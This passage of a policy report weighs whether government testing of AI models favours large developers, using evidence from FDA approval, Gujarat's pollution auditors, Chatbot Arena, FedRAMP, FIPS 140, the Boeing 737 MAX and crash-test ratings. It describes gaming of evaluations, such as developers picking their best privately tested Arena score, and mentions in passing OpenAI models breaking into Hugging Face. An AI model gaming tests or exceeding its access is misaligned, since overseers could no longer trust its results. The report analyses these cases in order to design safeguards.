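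The FDA favoured the first firm for drugs but the follower for devices, probably because the first device maker had more to find out. Stern describes drugs as "a relatively homogeneous category of products" with decades of regulation behind them, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*. The maker of the first drug for a disease already knows roughly what evidence the FDA wants, and waiting patients give officials a reason to hurry. The maker of a new kind of device often has to discover the requirements during the review.

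Small and young firms gained when officials made approval cheaper for them or gave them attention that investors could see. They lost when the rules required more evidence from every firm, as in 1962. In the DBRS case, the companies that gained, regardless of size, were those that already had a good result from a tester whose results suddenly counted.

These findings make it hard to defend a general rule that government approval entrenches incumbents. Predicting the effect more accurately would require knowing whether later applicants can learn from the first applicant's review, whether having one product on the market reduces the pressure to approve a second, and whether newcomers can get into the programme.

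### How closely AI testing matches these cases

| Feature | FDA approval | DBRS recognition | UK sandbox | AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a firm sell without it? | No | Yes, companies can issue bonds without a DBRS rating | Yes, if it gets any permission it needs in the ordinary way | Usually, except when officials restrict a model |
| What can customers or investors see? | Which products the FDA approved | The ratings | Which firms the regulator admitted | Most partners' names but few results |
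| Who takes part? | Every firm with a drug or high-risk device to sell | One new agency and the many companies it rated | Mainly start-ups | A few large developers |
| How long do products last? | Often many years | Bonds can last for decades | It varies | Often only months before a better model appears |

The FDA is a poor guide to how much AI testing affects entry, because AI developers give governments access to their models voluntarily, while a drug company earns nothing from its drug without approval. Stern (2013) also noted that FDA approval of a device often amounts to coverage by Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, whereas a CAISI agreement does not automatically bring a government customer. The FDA studies would become much more relevant if governments required approval for advanced models, as *Certified Safe* (2024) urges them to consider. They are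 also more relevant to a developer that officials have asked to delay a launch, because that developer does have to wait.

The comparison with medical devices depends most on whether testers keep their methods secret. Early AI developers carry some of the same burdens as the first maker of a new kind of device, since their engineers spend months helping testers learn how to examine a model. Later device makers benefited because the FDA published guidance. Suppose the first AI developer and its testers need 50 days to agree on how to test a new ability, and that knowing the method cuts this by 40%, as in Stern's data. If the testers publish the method, the next developer needs only 30 days, 20 fewer than the first developer did. If they keep it secret, the next developer also needs 50 days, while the first developer needs only 30 for its own next model.

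Current practice mixes the two. UK AISI's free testing software and CAISI's draft guide to measuring uplift help followers. The American framework and its classified threshold help developers that have already been through a review, and Sam Altman expected OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 to help it in this way.

The sandbox is the closest match for voluntary access, but its participants are very different from CAISI's. Investors already know OpenAI and Google, so they learn little from those companies' agreements with CAISI. The sandbox results are therefore weak evidence that testing has enriched CAISI's current partners, but better evidence that it would help small developers if CAISI admitted them. Even then, the benefit might be smaller than in Britain. The Financial Conduct Authority can reassure investors about how it will treat a product, whereas CAISI's own department banned Fable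 even after CAISI had approved the model's safeguards.

Few if any legal rules depend on an AI tester's results today, so such a tester resembles DBRS before February 2003. If a law or purchasing rule began to recognize a particular auditor's reports, developers with good reports from that auditor could benefit immediately. Researchers could then repeat Kisgen and Strahan's comparison, but only if the auditor had published its results before the rule changed. The White House Accord's auditors could make such a study possible by publishing a rating of each model from the start.

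Carpenter's drug model applies best to AI systems that defend computer networks. Once hospitals and banks have one capable system, they may press officials less for a second, so a newcomer's review could take longer even if its system is better. But AI systems improve so quickly that customers soon want a replacement, and Carpenter's model predicts that early entrants get less protection when new products arrive often. Frequent releases don't reduce the advantage of familiarity in the same way, because they give testers more chances to get to know a developer. Frequent staff changes at CAISI could even increase this advantage for large firms. Carpenter conjectures that turnover has this effect because new officials who lack their predecessors' knowledge can still rely on a large firm's public reputation.

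The small number of firms would make any of these effects hard to detect. Suppose that government reviews of AI models last 30 days on average, with a standard deviation of 15 days, and that newcomers wait 5 days longer than incumbents. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15/5)² ≈ 141

reviews in each group. A 15-day difference would need only about 16. CAISI's total by May 2026 was 40-odd evaluations, and none of its partners was a small start-up. Publishing the dates of each review would let researchers look for a large effect within a few years, but a delay of a few days could remain invisible for much longer, even if it was enough to cost a newcomer its launch.

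## Controlled experiments on auditors and on private access to tests

When researchers use a lottery to decide which firms get a new kind of audit, they don't have to worry that better firms chose it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports such an experiment, run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. It tested what happens when firms stop choosing and paying their own auditors. The closest experiments on AI developers concern Chatbot Arena, a privately run ranking of models. They provide direct evidence about AI companies, but the ranking measures user preferences, not safety.

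### Auditors assigned by lottery in Gujarat

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to send the regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in its air and water. Auditors need a new certificate every two years, can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificate for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably invented their readings.

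The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. For two years, 240 plants stayed under the old system and 233 had a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, from a central fund.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within two weeks and without warning.
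- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also retested some plants under the old system. The table shows how many readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, the range in which an auditor might put a made-up reading.

| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Retest readings just below the limit |
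|---|---|---|
| Plants chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, 7% of auditors' particulate readings exceeded the limit, compared with 59% of the retests. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. Better incentives therefore improved the work of existing auditors. This is encouraging for AI, where experienced auditors are scarce.

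About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others, mainly because they released less pollution into water. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

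The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because the regulator punished large violations more severely than small ones. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was up to 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty. An honest AI audit might likewise change little unless officials, customers or the company's own board act on it.

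### Why the experiment can't credit one change

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the changes separately.

They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without retests, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent readings. If retests were the only change, plants could still look for lenient auditors. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

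The evidence about two of the changes is weaker. When the accuracy bonuses began, auditors' pollution readings at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system after a surprise retest at one of their clients.

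Copying only the central payment would therefore be risky. If a government collected a levy from AI developers but let them keep choosing their auditors, as the signatories of the White House Accord do, auditors would still have a reason to please the developers. The Gujarat results support combining central payment with retests and the assignment of auditors by someone other than the developer.

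AI auditors would probably need more frequent retests than those in Gujarat because they write fewer reports. If each false report has an independent chance c of a retest, and a retest always exposes it, then the chance that n false reports all escape is

(1 − c)ⁿ

If each false report has a 20% chance of being caught (c = 0.2), an auditor who files ten has an 11% chance of escaping detection, while one who files two has a 64% chance. To catch the second auditor as often as the first, c would have to rise to 0.67. With only a handful of companies to audit, it may be simpler to retest every report.

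Random assignment would also cost more in AI, because an auditor has to learn how each company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such cases. An official body could pick each developer's auditor at random from a list of qualified laboratories and keep the two together for several models. This would also stop the leading developers from deciding which laboratories get the early experience that later clients may value.

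Under these reforms, the government institutes would still depend on developers for access. In Gujarat, the regulator could close a plant that filed no audit, yet about 30% of the plants in the experiment filed none in a typical year. A developer that disliked its assigned tester could leave a voluntary scheme.

### Who should get extra inspections

Random selection worked less well for deciding which plants to inspect. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate at a group of plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly. The sample was 960 plants, according to J-PAL, a research centre that runs experiments on social policy.

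The 2014 version of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* shows why counting inspections can mislead. Plants assigned extra inspections were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards, but the regulator did not find more of the extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit.

Officials were already sending inspectors to the plants they suspected most. Half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while the ones officials expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Using simulations based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

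For AI, this supports letting officials choose which models to test based on estimated danger, even though most of those models will come from large developers. Giving every small developer the same tests might be fairer, but it could take up scarce staff time without finding many dangers. Officials could still prevent developers from influencing who tests them.

But the regulator had poor information about pollution, and AI testers could also misjudge where the dangers are. Testers could reserve one test in ten for smaller developers that volunteer, and use a lottery if too many apply. This would show whether they are overlooking dangerous models. Researchers could also compare the later sales and funding of developers that won and lost the lottery. This would provide the missing comparison between similar tested and untested firms, although at first it would reveal only a large effect.

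### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by d points should win a share of their votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points, for example, means winning 64% of the votes.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these contests and found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model before release and could then publish a score for only the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, the most the researchers found on the main site. They counted ten for Google between January and March 2025, one for the start-up Reka and none for academic laboratories.

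The researchers identified the developers by asking the anonymous models who had made them, which isn't fully reliable. The Logic reports that Cohere Labs, where several of the researchers work, corrected its figures for Google after publication. Cohere competes on Arena, so its staff have an interest in the result.

The team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much luck affected the scores. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. But the ranking still separated them, so a developer that could choose which score to publish would have gained several places by luck.

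The two sides disagree widely about the total gain from private testing. In one passage, Singh and colleagues give a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but in another they give about 50 points from testing twenty. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes arrive. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, argues that Singh and colleagues confused luck with real differences between versions.

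A simple calculation separates the two. Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of q points and chance errors have one of e points. The best observed score will then exceed the average by about

m × √(q² + e²)

where m depends on the number of versions and is about 2 for 27 of them. Luck accounts for a share e²/(q² + e²) of this gain. If the versions are identical and e is 5, the gain is 10 points, all of it luck, which is close to Arena's estimate. If q is 15, the gain is 32 points, but only about 3 of those are luck. New votes would remove those 3 points and leave the rest.

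Arena considers the remaining gain desirable, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But a rival that got fewer than 27 attempts has a worse chance of finding its own best model. Private tests can therefore distort competition even when the published score is accurate.

Even 11 points could matter. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model won 58% of votes against the model in 20th place, which implies a gap of about 56 points. If the top 20 models were evenly spaced, 11 points would be worth about four places.

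In the Llama 4 case, the version tested also differed from the one the public could download. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was customised to please human voters. Arena then added the public version. Government testers face a similar risk if a developer changes a model after the test, so they should record exactly which version they examined.

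### What access to visitors' requests was worth

Developers also collect the requests that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% in its own statistics. Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Including these brings their total for open models to 38.6% across 124 models, which is close to Arena's figure.

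To estimate how much the Arena data helped, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, and an AI model compared the answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects.

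| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate without improving the exam score. This suggests that the copies learned what Arena's visitors ask for and didn't become more capable in general.

Arena points out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and no human voters, so the result doesn't show how far a model would rise in the live ranking. Singh and colleagues answer that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the live ones. This only partly answers the objection, because a model trained on Arena data could do unusually well on ArenaHard. They also trained only one copy of the model on each data mixture, so repeating the experiment might give somewhat different numbers.

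Almost three quarters of the improvement came from the first 30% of the training examples, or about 50,000. If larger models respond the same way, giving every developer an equal sample of moderate size would remove much of the leaders' advantage, even if they still had more data.

### Arena's rule changes and equal practice

Arena denied favouring large developers. It said that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they made more models. It has since changed some of its rules. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, written under the company's earlier name, promised a public list of retired models from June 15, 2025, and all the votes behind the ranking from July 1.

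Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model that its developer tested privately has a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after release. These later votes address the risk that a model scored well in private testing by luck. But developers can still test several versions and get the results and conversations privately. The rules set no fixed limit on the number of versions and don't require Arena to publish the scores of withdrawn versions. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, suggesting three versions at a time, and for publication of those scores.

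Government testing could develop the same imbalance if CAISI opened its agreements to everyone but tested models in the order they arrived. Companies with many models would fill the queue and learn the most about the tests. Reserving some tests for each developer would be fairer than giving every developer an equal right to apply.

Giving developers equal practice shouldn't mean giving them less, however, because they also use private tests to repair their safeguards. Testers could let developers practise on one set of problems and use new ones for the final test.

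Hays and colleagues propose a further safeguard for public rankings. Each developer ranks its own models, and if the votes contradict its order, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. Suppose Cohere had ranked its two identical copies without knowing the votes. If it put the copy that scored 1,052 first, both would get 1,052, and if it put the other first, that copy would keep its 1,069. Cohere's best score would be that of the copy it ranked first, so submitting a second copy would give it no extra chance at a high score. The proposal covers models that a developer submits publicly, but government testers could apply the same idea by asking a developer, before the final test, which version it intends to release.

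Buyers should also be cautious about small differences in rank. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even if its developer had tested no hidden versions. If CAISI's work with GSA leads to scores that agencies use for purchases, grouping models that the tests can't reliably separate would keep agencies from awarding contracts based on chance differences in scores.

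## Case histories of certification in computing, aviation and cars

Experiments can measure a rule's average effect, but they rarely show how officials come to approve a product they doubt. Case histories from cloud computing, encryption, aviation and cars show this in more detail. These four cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval schemes fail.

Lock-in, gaming and plain error can all produce a bad approval, and they need different remedies. Lock-in can come from the cost of getting a new product approved as well as the cost of replacing an old one. A firm games a test when it improves its result without improving what the test is supposed to measure. A plain error is a mistake that people could have made without lock-in or gaming.

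### What FedRAMP approval costs

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services, the computing and software that agencies use over the internet. The government set it up in 2011 so that one review could serve every agency. Under the traditional route, a provider hires an accredited private assessor and finds an agency to sponsor it. The agency reviews the evidence and authorises the service, and FedRAMP staff then check the file.

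The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked 13 providers what this had cost them. Eight gave estimates, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.6 million, according to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024). One small business spent about $3 million, including changes to its computer systems. Some providers left out their own staff's time, so the figures aren't fully comparable, and the sample was too small to represent the whole industry.

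Sponsoring a provider is also expensive. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated that it spent $380,000 on sponsoring each of 27 services. Other agencies can reuse the sponsor's work, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. Four providers, two of them small, told GAO that agencies wanted their product but did not want to sponsor it. A newcomer without a government customer could therefore be unable to get the approval it needed to win one.

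GAO recorded delays but did not measure the average length of a review. A critic quoted by FedRAMP (2025) estimated that a review takes 12 to 18 months for a new product and 4 to 12 months for a significant change to an approved one. GSA, which runs the programme, estimated an average of more than a year in 2024, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025).

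These costs kept some firms out. In GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026), officials at 11 of 24 agencies said they had failed to buy a cloud service, or had waited much longer for it, because the vendor couldn't or wouldn't go through FedRAMP. Interior Department officials said small companies generally couldn't afford the process. The housing department had to restart a purchase when its vendor gave up an approval that cost too much to maintain.

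FedRAMP certification is not a complete barrier to selling cloud services to federal agencies. Nine agencies admitted in early 2023 that they were using unapproved cloud services. In July 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs clarified that a vendor doesn't need an existing certification to win a cloud contract (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*).

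### How Microsoft's GCC High got approved

Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a version of its Office software for sensitive government data. FedRAMP approved it after almost five years of doubts, according to a 2026 ProPublica investigation based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department reviewed GCC High, authorised it in early 2020 and soon used it throughout the department. The authorisation put the product on FedRAMP's public marketplace as "in process", and other agencies could start using it. FedRAMP's staff began their own review in April.

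The reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data is encrypted as it travels between servers. Microsoft said this was too difficult for the whole product, so the reviewers asked about its email service first. Months later the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy without the details they needed. Former reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams. A former reviewer said that two assessors Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, told FedRAMP privately that they couldn't get complete information. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet.

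In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director ended the process and told Microsoft to start again. Microsoft appealed to the Justice Department, whose chief information officer took Microsoft's side at a meeting that December. (Microsoft hired that official in 2025 and says the hiring was unrelated to the decision.) By the time of the meeting, the product had spread to other agencies and to defence contractors, some of which worried that they would break Pentagon rules if FedRAMP refused it.

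A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a new team. The team reviewed only two of the many services in GCC High and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". But it noted that a refusal would affect several agencies already using the product. FedRAMP approved GCC High on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks.

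The final decision is a clear case of lock-in, and it may even have been sensible by that stage. Let R be the expected loss from a product's weak security, B its advantage over the next-best product, and S the cost of switching once agencies use it. Before anyone uses the product, officials should refuse it if

R > B

Once agencies depend on it, they should refuse it only if

R > B + S

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that R is $30 million, B is $10 million and S is $50 million. Officials should then refuse the product in 2020 and approve it in 2024, even though its security hasn't changed. FedRAMP's worst mistake was therefore to let agencies adopt GCC High during an open-ended review, because S grew while the reviewers waited for answers.

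A vendor that understands this has a reason to win users before it answers questions. ProPublica's evidence doesn't show that Microsoft delayed on purpose. John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, said the company may have been "incompetent" at drawing the diagrams because no standard for them existed. FedRAMP sent Microsoft a template, which weakens this explanation. But people who had worked on Microsoft's cloud said its engineers struggled to map the old code underneath it.

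Microsoft rejects the criticism. Lorimer, a Microsoft vice president, calls the review "comprehensive and exhaustive" in *Built on Trust* (2026). He says that approvals with a list of remaining problems are standard practice and that providers remain under continuous monitoring. That safeguard depends on agencies reading what providers send them. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found that the agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three. GAO did not name the systems, so this isn't evidence about GCC High itself.

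Lock-in this strong may be less likely for AI models. The Pentagon moved most of its AI work off Anthropic's models in under four months, whereas a department's email and documents are much harder to move. The risk will grow if agencies build more of their daily work around one developer's agents. A deadline for the review, with a ban on new government users if the developer misses it, would keep S from growing in the meantime.

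### The FedRAMP 20x reform

GSA announced a replacement process, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. Providers submit security measurements that software can check instead of long written descriptions, and they don't need an agency sponsor. GSA aims to have at least 80% of the requirements checked automatically. The new process opened to all providers in summer 2026, and the programme will stop accepting new applications under the old process on June 11, 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). Providers approved under the old process must also adopt new rules by January 1, 2027.

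Approvals rose from 49 in fiscal 2024 to 144 in fiscal 2025, and FedRAMP says it cleared its backlog. GSA estimated in August 2025 that an approval took about five weeks. Automated checks can't explain most of the increase, because the first 20x pilot had produced only 12 approvals by the end of fiscal 2025. At least 132 of the 144 must have come through the old route.

Less thorough review might explain part of it. ProPublica reports that FedRAMP has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, and that former staff call it little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replies that FedRAMP's role is to give agencies enough information to judge the risk, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. Officials could help settle this by comparing security failures in services approved before and after the change, adjusting for how widely agencies used each service.

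GSA's reply also fits poorly with another part of the reform. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), part of the draft rules, bars agencies from adding security requirements to a certified service unless the agency's head, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need. This saves newcomers from repeating the same review for every customer, but a mistaken approval can spread more easily because agencies have less freedom to be stricter than FedRAMP.

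So far the reform seems to have helped at least some newer AI companies. In autumn 2026 Perplexity, an AI search company, became the first to complete the full new process at "Class C", roughly the old "moderate" level. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that OpenAI's ChatGPT already had a Class C certification from the pilot, and that Anthropic was among the providers of nearly 100 products that had started the process. Perplexity was not one of CAISI's five announced testing partners in May. FedRAMP examines how a service protects government data, not whether its model could help someone make a weapon, but it is the approval that federal buyers of AI use.

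The programme's director, Pete Waterman, has also taken a harder line on repairs, saying after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly should not sell to agencies, according to Nextgov's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026). Removing a large supplier that many agencies depend on would be stronger evidence that FedRAMP can now overcome lock-in.

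### FIPS 140 and changes to approved software

FIPS 140 is the US government's security standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data. Federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive unclassified information. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and NIST and Canada's cyber security centre then review the laboratory's report and issue a certificate.

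The certificate covers a particular version of the module. If the vendor changes the code, even to fix a security flaw, the new version isn't validated until the vendor gets the change approved. An agency may then have to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate.

In 2013, the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used free encryption library, learned that one of the random-number generators in their validated module didn't work at all. The laboratory tests had missed this plain error. The developers chose not to repair it, because changing a validated module would take considerable money and effort, and they decided to remove the generator instead. Cryptographers already suspected the generator of containing a back door. The error showed that nobody was using it, so little harm was done.

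Waiting times make the problem worse. Laboratories and vendors commonly reported waits of more than a year in 2023 and 2024. OpenSSL released version 3.1.2 in August 2023 and received its certificate in March 2025, about 19 months later, in the same week that public support for the 3.1 series ended. If serious flaws turned up at random once every two years on average, the chance of at least one during such a wait would be

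1 − e^(−19/24) ≈ 55%

The true rate varies by module. OpenSSL limits the damage by keeping its validated module separate, so users can update the rest of the library.

NIST has good reason to require testing of cryptographic modules. According to its early figures, laboratories found security flaws in almost half of the first 164 modules, and vendors could fix them before the modules reached customers. Vendors that could freely change their code after validation might also introduce new flaws, but restricting changes slows urgent repairs as well as harmful changes.

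The rules are now more flexible. NIST has a faster route for changes that fix publicly listed vulnerabilities. A FedRAMP policy from early 2025 lets cloud providers use updates to a validated module before the updates have their own certificates, and FedRAMP's 2026 rules include a section on cryptographic modules. Agencies can also keep some modules with expired certificates in existing systems, but they shouldn't buy them for new ones.

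FIPS 140 has probably done more to keep agencies on old product versions than to keep them with established companies. Two providers told GAO that they had to change their encryption to meet the newest standard, FIPS 140-3, which is a real burden. But a small firm can avoid most of the wait for validation by building its product around someone else's validated module.

AI developers change their products far more often than this. Anthropic trained and deployed a new safeguard for Fable 5 within 18 days of the government's order. If a certificate had covered only the version that officials tested, the new safeguard would have voided it. A certification scheme for AI could let developers add urgent safeguards immediately and have testers check them afterwards, while requiring a new test before any change that makes the model more capable.

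### The Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner needs a type certificate, a finding by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that its design meets the safety rules. Boeing received one for the 737 in 1967 and amended it for each later version. A maker amending a certificate must generally bring significantly changed parts up to current rules. It can follow older rules for other parts, or where meeting the current ones would be impractical.

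Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, soon after Airbus began selling a more fuel-efficient version of its rival A320. Boeing amended the 737's existing certificate, which let it keep much of the old cockpit. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had estimated the cost of meeting a newer rule on cockpit alerts at more than $10 billion, and that the FAA had granted an exception.

Airlines would also save money if their 737 pilots could fly the MAX without simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training, which would have come to $150 million on Southwest's first order of 150. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to present each new feature as a small change.

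One such feature was MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines sat further forward and changed how the aircraft handled in some steep manoeuvres. During development Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail's horizontal surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6 in the original design. The software relied on a single sensor, and false readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

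The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. About 45 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing organisation of about 1,500 people. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS in fragments, and that the FAA knew too little about the system to assess it properly. FAA engineers had seen the weaker version of MCAS and did not fully re-examine the stronger one.

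There are serious arguments for delegation. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. An expert committee appointed by the transport secretary also defended the amended certificate in January 2020, finding that treating the MAX as a new type would not have made it safer. That conclusion seems too strong, because a new type would have had to meet the modern rule on alerts, and Boeing would have had less reason to play down MCAS. But a new certificate alone wouldn't have fixed a design that relied on one sensor.

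That reliance was an engineering error, as was Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise and correct a false activation within seconds. In a January 2021 settlement, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set the training requirements. The deception was gaming, or worse, since it changed what the agency required without changing the risk. A jury later acquitted the only pilot charged.

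After the crashes, regulators grounded the MAX, in the United States for 20 months. Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors and limited how often it could activate, and the FAA required simulator training after all. A law passed in December 2020 made manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. It also barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying airliners without modern cockpit alerts. When two further versions of the MAX were going to miss that deadline, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements, so the lock-in continued even after the crashes and the reform.

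Government testers face a similar choice when an AI developer calls a new model a minor update. They can't repeat every test, and the developer knows best what has changed. Measuring the model's abilities would be a safer way to decide than relying on the version number or the developer's description. A few quick tests on every release could show whether a model has changed enough to need a full review.

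### The insurers' small-overlap crash test

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Carmakers can still sell a car with a bad rating, so the tests work through publicity and buyers' choices. In this respect, voluntary AI testing is closer to these ratings than to FAA certification, except that the institute publishes its results.

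In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Such a crash largely misses the car's main energy-absorbing structures, and many cars did badly. Carmakers strengthened their designs, and the ratings improved.

In 2016 the institute checked whether passengers had benefited too, by running the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had the top rating, "good", for the driver's side. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned "good" for the passenger's side. The structure of the Toyota RAV4 pushed 13 inches further into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's, and the institute said the car would have been rated "poor".

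This is close to a direct observation of the split between tested and untested effort in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, because both sides belong to the same car. Not every maker necessarily gamed the test, since only the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue had visibly different structures on the two sides. The other makers that fell short may have mistakenly believed that a design that worked for the driver would work equally well for the passenger. The Tucson protected both, so it was possible for a maker to do so.

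The institute was partly responsible for this result. David Zuby, then its head of research, said it had encouraged makers to improve the driver's side first if that let them strengthen more models quickly. This was a reasonable way to save lives early, because every moving car had a driver but only some had a front passenger. The uneven cars were better for drivers than the older designs and probably no worse for passengers. The harm came from ratings that could mislead buyers about the front passenger seat. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

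The institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and ten of the first 13 midsize cars were rated "good". Starting with the 2018 awards, a car needed an "acceptable" or "good" rating on that side to win the institute's highest award. The 13 cars weren't new versions of the seven SUVs, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison. Some makers had also had a year's warning from the 2016 study.

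Choosing the side at random might have prevented the problem without any extra crashes. Suppose a good rating is worth V to a maker and strengthening the passenger's side costs c. If the institute always tests the driver's side, the maker gains nothing from the extra work. If it tests either side with equal probability and keeps its choice secret until the test, the work pays whenever

V/2 > c

For AI, a government could publish a list of ten dangers and secretly choose three to test in each model. Developers would profit from working on any one danger if a good test result was worth more than about 3.3 times the cost of the work. They would know which dangers they were responsible for, but not which three to concentrate on. A government should still test the gravest dangers every time, because missing a weakness in a model's defences against biological misuse could do far more harm than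 a misleading car rating.

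## Surveys and counts where approval is compulsory

Two compulsory schemes provide figures for a whole market, unlike the case histories. In the European Union, manufacturers need a certificate before selling any new medical device except the simplest. In China, companies must register chatbots and similar AI services before offering them to the public. Both schemes give some idea of how compulsory AI testing might affect market entry.

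### Europe's notified bodies

The EU's Medical Device Regulation dates from 2017 and has applied since May 2021. Governments authorise notified bodies, which are mostly private firms, to certify most devices. The manufacturer chooses a notified body and pays its fees. The body checks the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing and making products, and, for riskier devices, the product's technical file.

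"Legacy devices", certified under the older rules, can stay on sale during a transition period if they meet certain conditions, but a new device can't go on sale until it is certified. A long queue therefore hurts newcomers more than established firms, which can keep selling their old products while they wait.

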